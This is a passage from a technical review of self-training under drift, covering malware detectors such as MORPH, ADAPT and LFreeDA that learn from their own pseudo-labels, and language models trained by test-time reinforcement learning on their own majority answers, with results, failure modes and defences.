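The improved version, DroidEvolver++, did not solve the problem. In *MORPH*, Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) tested it with and without its self-updates on Android apps from 2020 and 2021. The updates lowered its F1 by 2.65 points. Its average F1 was 23.3%, compared with 53.8% for their own method, MORPH.

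However, self-poisoning accounts for little of that 30-point gap. Without updates, DroidEvolver++ would have scored about 26%, and MORPH's neural network scored about 50% without any adaptation, so most of the gap comes from replacing linear models with a neural network. The comparison with and without updates is better evidence about self-training. The damage in that comparison was modest, perhaps because the models had little accuracy left to lose.

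### Different thresholds for the two classes

MORPH treats the two verdicts differently because malware changes more than harmless software does. Malware authors try to make their software look harmless, but hardly any developer tries to make software look malicious. A low-confidence "malicious" verdict is therefore often right, and is more reliable than a low-confidence "benign" one.

Each month, MORPH randomly picks "malicious" verdicts with a probability above 0.6, then takes an equal number of its most confident "benign" verdicts. Half of every training batch is original apps with their true labels. On the Android apps, this raised the F1 by about 4 points over the frozen network and cut the rate of missed malware by almost 15 points. On Windows programs, where drift was milder, the F1 rose by less than a point. Alam and colleagues saw slight self-poisoning towards the end of the Android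 test.

ADAPT, from July 2025, lets the thresholds move. For each class it combines a fixed base threshold $\tau$ with $\mu$, the model's average confidence on the programs that it puts in that class this month:

$$\tau^{\text{new}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau$$

With a base of 0.63 for "malicious", $\lambda = 0.3$ and an average confidence of 0.80, the threshold is 0.68. If malware changes and the average falls to 0.70, the threshold drops to 0.65 and more doubtful samples pass it.

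The tuned base thresholds for one Android dataset were 0.63 to 0.70 for "malicious" and 0.96 to 0.98 for "benign". In the trojan example, these thresholds exclude the 80 wrong "benign" labels, which have 80% confidence, and keep the 20 correct "malicious" ones. The next model then learns the family from 20 correct labels.

ADAPT then makes altered copies of the selected programs by replacing some features with values from other programs of the same class. It keeps a copy only if the current model still gives it the same label. It also uses mixup to keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. On one dataset, a plain XGBoost model was clearly overconfident, and the altered copies and mixup together made it much less so. Each month, the model trains on all of this data and the original labelled data.

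The tests covered five datasets, with three kinds of model and five runs each. The table gives the F1 of the best ADAPT model on each dataset, and of the same kind of model when it stays frozen or retrains on true labels:

| Test data | Malicious share | Frozen | ADAPT | Retrained on true labels | DroidEvolver++ | Best other self-training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | 3.9% | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% | 34.7% | 49.8% |
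| Android, 2013–2018 | 7.4% | 57.0% | 76.8% | 89.0% | 42.3% | 75.3% |
| Windows, 2020 | 45.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 90.8% | 98.8% |
| Windows, 2018 | 52.8% | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 76.9% | 89.8% |
| PDF files, 2012 | 13.0% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 60.8% | 97.4% |

ADAPT improved scores a lot on the two Android datasets and by about a point or less on the others, where the frozen model was already good. Choosing the best model for each dataset makes ADAPT look slightly better. On the older Android apps, the frozen XGBoost scored 66.5%, so the gain over the best frozen model was 10 points rather than 20. The best version of ADAPT beat MORSE, a method for noisy malware labels, by 1.5 points on those apps, but ADAPT with XGBoost scored lower than MORSE.

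How much each part helped depended on the model. In the first six months of that test, dropping mixup lowered the neural network's score by 3.7 points and the tree-based models' scores by at most 0.2. Replacing the class-specific thresholds with a single high one lowered the neural network's score by 4.0 points and XGBoost's by 0.3.

### Where ADAPT still fails

The best model on the 2020–2021 Android apps still missed 56.6% of the malware. ADAPT can learn a new family only if the model already labels some of its members correctly. If the detector had given all 100 trojans a 1% probability of being malicious, they would all have met the threshold for a benign label, and the next model would have learned that they were harmless, with no evidence to the contrary. Alam and colleagues saw the same problem in MORPH and concluded that full automation is not always possible and that some families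 need an analyst.

Low thresholds for "malicious" also lead to more false alarms. On the older Android apps, ADAPT reduced the share of malware that XGBoost missed from 42.7% to 22.2%, but increased its false alarm rate from 0.97% to 2.26%. If these monthly averages apply to the whole test set, ADAPT caught about 2,850 more malicious apps and raised about 2,260 more false alarms. Whether the extra detections justify the extra alarms depends on who has to deal with the alarms. Wrong "malicious" labels also became more frequent over time, especially after four years.

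ADAPT depends heavily on the original labelled data. When it retrained XGBoost on pseudo-labels alone, the model was still slightly better than the frozen one over the first 18 months of the older Android apps. Over a longer period its F1 averaged 61.2%, below the frozen model's 66.5% on the full test. As with the averaged teachers on long image streams, a test that ended after 18 months would have missed the failure.

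ADAPT has no defence against planted samples, and the paper leaves that problem open.

### Labels from one view of a program, training on another

LFreeDA (November 2025) uses one model to supply the labels and a separate detector to learn from them. It represents each Windows program as a small greyscale image, made by reading its bytes as pixels, and as a control-flow graph, which records the program's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. The graph holds more information about what the program does, but the labelling method has to reconstruct its inputs, which becomes impractical for graphs with thousands of blocks.

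The first step trains a network on images of old programs with true labels and new programs without labels. The network learns features that look the same in both groups, so that a classifier trained on the old programs also works on the new ones. The classifier then labels the new programs.

The second step keeps a label only if the network's confidence is at least 95% and the program is not an outlier among programs with the same label. The third step trains the final detector on the graphs of the old programs and of the new programs whose labels were kept. This step uses a technique from *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* that also learns features shared by old and new programs.

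The process starts again from the true labels at every update. A wrong label can harm this month's detector, but next month's labels come from a new network that never trained on it, so errors cannot build up across updates.

Li and Bertino trained on malware from March to May 2024 and tested month by month from August to December. The filter kept 61% of the programs and raised label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2%. The final detector averaged 82% accuracy and an F1 of 79%. It was 7.6 to 12.6 percentage points more accurate than detectors without adaptation, and 2.8 to 4 points less accurate than detectors trained on true labels for every new program. Li and Bertino compare the result to what the underlying technique achieved with 300 true labels.

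The harmless programs came from clean Windows installations and had no dates, so only the malware drifted, which makes the test easier than real use. About a third of the programs were malicious, a far larger share than an operator would normally see.

On a third dataset, with seven malware families and a harmless class, the method reached only 52.9% accuracy and did worse than the underlying technique with ten true labels per class. Li and Bertino blame the small size of some classes and recommend at least 244 unlabelled samples per class. That recommendation rests on little evidence, because 244 is the cutoff for the largest quarter of only eight classes. Two classes had 250 and 327 samples, and the other six had at most 229. The method also assumes that new programs belong to the same classes as the old ones. This works for "malicious" and "benign", but it means the method cannot name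 a new family.

### Fifty true labels a month

*ADAPT* also tested what happens when an analyst labels 50 apps each month. Choosing the apps about which the model is least certain is a form of active learning, in which the model's own state determines which labels to buy. The table gives the F1 on the two Android sets:

| Monthly retraining | Apps from 2020–2021 | Apps from 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
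| XGBoost, 50 random apps labelled | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Contrastive neural network, 50 uncertain apps labelled | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| XGBoost, 50 uncertain apps labelled | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| The same, with ADAPT's pseudo-labels | 81.7% | 89.4% |

The choice of apps raised F1 by 19 points on the newer set and 9.5 on the older one. The pseudo-labels then added less than a point, but on the older apps they cut the share of malware missed from 15.8% to 9.6% and raised the false alarm rate from 0.36% to 0.79%.

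These scores aren't reliably comparable with those in the earlier table, where XGBoost retrained on true labels for every app scored only 68.3% on the newer set. It is hard to see why retraining on 50 labels would work better than retraining on all of them, so the two experiments probably differ in their settings or in how they score the labelled apps. Comparisons within each table are safer.

Fifty labels a month also cover a larger share of the apps in these tests than they would in practice. The newer set has about 1,160 apps a month, of which about 46 are malicious, so the analyst could in principle look at every malicious app. If the share of apps labelled matters, labelling the same 4.3% of 300,000 samples would take about 13,000 labels a month, or the work of seven or eight analysts.

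With 100 labels a month, MORPH replaced every second round of labelling with an update on pseudo-labels, which halved the analyst's work and left performance about the same. When Alam and colleagues instead kept the 100 labels every month and added pseudo-labels for the remaining apps, the F1 of a contrastive detector rose by about 3.5 points. They also found that true labels reduce the self-poisoning from wrong pseudo-labels.

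CITADEL combines the model's own labels with labels from an analyst. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled app, one with 1% of its yes-or-no features flipped and one with 5%. If the model's confidence on the first copy is at least 95%, its verdict on that copy becomes the label for the second. To choose apps for the analyst to label, CITADEL adds up three scores: how close the two classes are in probability, how far the app is from the nearest labelled one, and how low the model's confidence is. The distance score can find an unfamiliar app that the model confidently classifies as harmless, which selecting by uncertainty alone would miss.

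With 40% of the samples labelled, CITADEL reached an F1 of 82.7% on Android apps from 2019 to 2021 and 77.7% on apps from 2013 to 2025. A version trained once with 30% of the samples labelled, and given no monthly labels, scored 58.7% and 34.3% on the same two sets. An earlier active-learning detector scored 92.4% on a seven-year dataset but only 43% on the 2013 to 2025 set, so a few labels a month do not guarantee stability over a decade either. CITADEL's 40% is also a far larger share than was labelled in the other tests.

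### Labels from the other members of an ensemble

DroidEvolver's models learn from each other's verdicts rather than their own. SLEADE, an ensemble method for general data streams with few true labels, uses the same idea. Its members in the majority train those in the minority, and a label counts for more when the majority is more confident.

This works well if the members make different mistakes. Suppose five models are each wrong on 20% of programs, independently. When four agree and one dissents, the four are right 98.5% of the time, so the dissenter gets a label far more likely to be correct than its own. When the split is three to two, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model.

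Models trained on the same old malware make correlated mistakes about a new family. If all five models label a trojan harmless, they don't disagree, so none of them learns from it. If only one recognises the trojan, the majority vote that would ordinarily correct a stray error instead trains that model to call the trojan harmless.

*ADAPT* tested Insomnia, a method it adapted from network security in which a neural network and an XGBoost model supply labels for each other. On the two Android datasets, the pair beat frozen models of both kinds, with F1 scores of 49.8% and 68.1%, although its performance on the older apps declined sharply after two years. On the Windows and PDF datasets, it did worse than either kind of frozen model.

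An advantage of SLEADE over DroidEvolver is that its models also receive occasional true labels. In malware detection, disagreement between models may be more useful for choosing which programs an analyst should check than for producing labels. If four models classify an app as harmless and one correctly classifies it as a trojan, a single true label can prevent the fifth model from being trained on the others' mistake.

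## Language models that train on their own majority answers

The detector ensembles in the last section had at most five votes. A language model can cast as many as its operator's budget allows, because random sampling can produce a different answer each time it is given the same question. If 20 of 64 answers to a maths question agree and no other answer appears more than five times, the shared answer can serve as a pseudo-label.

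*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, a method that trains a language model on its own majority answers. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. For each unlabelled question, the model writes 64 answers and the software takes the most common one as the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The model trains on 32 of the answers. It goes through the question set 10 to 80 times, so each new label comes from an updated model.

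Three of the test sets contain competition maths: MATH-500, the harder AMC and the hardest, AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer before and after training on the same questions without their solutions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
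| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 35.6% to 68.1% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% to 24.0% | 32.6% to 59.3% | 55.8% to 83.2% | 33.2% to 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% to 10.0% | 23.3% to 32.3% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% to 46.7% | 57.8% to 69.1% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the first model did almost as well as it did with reinforcement learning on the true answers.

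### What more votes can fix

Suppose the right answer to a question has a probability of 0.30, and 14 wrong answers have 0.05 each. Now suppose instead that one wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the right one still has 0.30, and six others have 0.05 each. The table shows how often the most common answer is right:

| Answers sampled | Wrong answers scattered | One wrong answer at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
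| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 64 | over 99% | about 17% |
| 256 | over 99% | about 3% |

Majority voting over many samples gives nearly perfect labels when the correct answer is the model's most common one, even if most of its individual answers are wrong. If a wrong answer is the most common, adding votes makes that answer more likely to become the label.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, put this in a formula for questions with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 0 if the model's more probable answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and let $V$ be the probability that the sampled majority differs from that answer. The label is then wrong with probability

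$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

Taking more votes reduces $V$ exponentially but leaves $B$ unchanged. The votes don't reveal $B$ either, because a decisive majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

Wrong majorities are common on hard questions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its majority labels were right, and that share rarely passed 50% as training went on. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

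### Why training on wrong labels can still help

Zuo and colleagues explain the gains on AIME by counting how many rewards were correct rather than how many labels were. When a label is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it still correctly earns 0. Their model's wrong answers varied so much that 92% of the initial rewards were correct.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because on a question with a wrong label every answer that earns a reward of 1 is wrong. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that the usual training algorithm makes this worse. It rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so if a share $f$ of the answers match the label, each of them counts with a weight of

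$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

The weight is 2.2 if one answer in six matches the label and 0.5 if four in five match. Multiplying the weight by the share of matching answers gives the total push towards the label, which is 0.37 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. A label that few answers match therefore influences the model almost as strongly as one that most answers match.

Another explanation is that training mostly changes how the model answers in general. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by majority vote on AIME alone, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.7% to 65.5%, compared with 73.0% when it trained on MATH-500 itself. AIME's thirty hard questions, many of which presumably had wrong labels, can hardly have taught the model the mathematics it needed for MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues found that the same model's answers to the easiest MATH-500 questions shrank from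 about 2,300 tokens (word fragments) to about 600, so part of what it learned may have been to stop once it had an answer.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of this model, which its makers had already trained to answer questions, scored 73.2% on MATH-500 before any adaptation. Voting raised the score to only 77.9%. The two papers sampled answers slightly differently, but much of the largest gains seems to come from ability that ordinary training also brings out.

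*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that after 30 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B had improved from 40.8% to 62.1% on MATH-500, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on a set of logic problems, where it had little existing ability for the training to bring out.

### What happens to a question with a wrong majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated voting leads. If the majority answer has a probability $p$, the best response to one round of rewards raises it to

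$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Suppose $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2. In the second example above, the wrong answer goes from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84 in three rounds, while the right answer falls from 0.30 to 0.08. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and its probability keeps growing, that probability approaches 1 and all other answers disappear.

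They also trained a small model on about 17,000 maths questions. At first, majority labels worked as well as true ones. Later, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, and the variety of answers shrank faster than with true labels. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the questions. Rewarding a high total probability instead produced overly short answers, and rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text.

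The best evidence on individual questions comes from Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They followed each question through training with three models on two maths sets. The models could already solve 44.5% of the questions at the start, learned to solve another 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the questions, but Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8%.

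Comparing 21.6% with 0.7% exaggerates the harm somewhat, because "worse" must include partial losses, while "learned" covers only questions that went from unsolved to solved. Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which would be impossible if it had lost 53.8% of the questions completely.

Still, the right answer disappeared from many votes. In Llama's run on MATH-500, it made up 41.1% of the samples while the majority was still changing and 3.3% once the majority had settled. When the model's answers to a question got worse, they rarely recovered.

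Wang and colleagues scored every run at its last step, so an early peak did not count toward a method's score. Across 30 combinations of model and test set, plain voting collapsed in three and ended below the unadapted model in four more. RENT, which rewards low entropy much as Tent does, collapsed in 11.

### Defences

**Dropping questions with low agreement.** SCRL, the method of Yan and colleagues, accepts a label only if at least 37.5% of the answers agree and the lead over the runner-up is more than 12.5 percentage points. It also marks answers as wrong if they are both rare and unusually uncertain. At their expected shares, both examples above would fail this test, so the rule avoids the wrong label at 0.40 but also discards the right one at 0.30. It would accept a wrong answer at 0.50.

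SCRL helped most where plain voting broke down. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.1% with SCRL, while plain voting peaked at 10.8% and then declined. But with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored four points lower than plain voting on the same set.

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces majority voting with a search for the group of matching answers whose reasoning is most alike and most confident. If there are 8 right answers and 24 identical wrong ones, and both groups are equally confident, the right group must be 3.3 times as closely linked to win. With the confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured, the right group can win with slightly weaker links than the wrong group's. If the wrong answers are the more confident ones, the advantage goes to them. Over 42 combinations of model and test set, CoRE gained 21.7 points on average, compared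 with 20.4 for plain voting. It did better than voting in 27 cases and worse in 13.

**Limiting the updates.** Stopping early would avoid the collapse that He and colleagues saw, but an operator without true labels can't tell when accuracy peaks. Early stopping also wouldn't have made plain voting work on Minerva, where even its peak accuracy was low. Lin and colleagues propose a signal that needs no true labels, the share of questions whose majority answer has recently changed. This share drops before accuracy does. Their method, TTRL-Guard, gives less weight to questions whose label keeps changing, and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on questions where the vote was once contested and has since settled.

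Skipping updates alone raised the average over four maths sets by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and the full method raised it by 2.1 to 5.1. The rule can't distinguish a contested question that has settled on the right answer from one that has settled on the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues weaken updates when the vote is close. They also store a model's answers to a question when all of them agree, and train on the stored answers if the majority later changes. This protects a unanimous answer equally whether it is right or wrong. Removing the store lowered accuracy in one test from 58.4% to 56.3%.

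**Checking with code.** All these methods rely on the model's own answers. T³RL, the method of Liao and colleagues, adds outside evidence. A second model turns each solution into a short program, and an answer that the program confirms counts as five votes. Suppose 26 of 64 answers share an error and 19 are right. If the check confirms 4 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, the wrong answer gets 42 votes and the right one gets 59.

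T³RL gives extra votes to answers that a checker confirms. This changed 5% of the labels on AIME and 13% on MATH-500, and T³RL beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8%, but most gains on MATH-500 were smaller than the variation between runs. The checker was right only about 73% of the time, and discarding every unconfirmed answer worked less well than giving confirmed ones extra votes.

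The clearest result came from logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, where a solver can check answers reliably. The unadapted model got 52.1% right, voting alone lowered this to 48.6%, and voting with the solver raised it to 78.5%. Of these defences, only checking answers with a program can overturn a confident error that looks unanimous, and it works only for tasks that a program can check.

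### Fixed question sets and changing streams

All of these reinforcement-learning tests used fixed question sets, and in most, the model was scored on the same questions it had trained on. Zuo and colleagues list streaming data as future work, and none of the later studies described here ran the method on a stream whose questions change. The models were small by current standards, with 1 to 32 billion weights.

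These results may not carry over to a stream. He and colleagues argue that small sets are safer because training on them changes the model only locally. On a stream, each question may come only once, so a wrong majority has less time to become fixed for that question, but changes in the model's general behaviour can keep building up. The closest evidence is the run on 17,000 questions, which collapsed even though the kind of question stayed the same.

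Tests on changing streams exist for models that understand text without writing long solutions. *CTTA-T*, from December 2025, gives the example of a model trained on film reviews that then has to judge restaurant and book reviews. Its benchmark presents sequences of such changes for sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and question answering, including changes of language.

CTTA-T labels texts with an averaged teacher and checks the uncertain labels in a way that resembles voting. If the teacher's prediction has low entropy, the student trains on it directly. If not, the teacher predicts again several times with random parts of the network switched off, and CTTA-T scores how consistently each class comes out. It drops the text if even the best score is low, and otherwise adjusts the label towards the consistent classes.

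The repeated predictions share nearly all their weights, so comparing them can expose a doubtful label but not a mistake that the whole network makes. If the teacher mistakes a sarcastic restaurant review for praise every time, the label passes the check. The check doesn't cover confident mistakes at all. The finding that every rival method collapsed on long sequences comes from this single study, whose researchers also built the benchmark.
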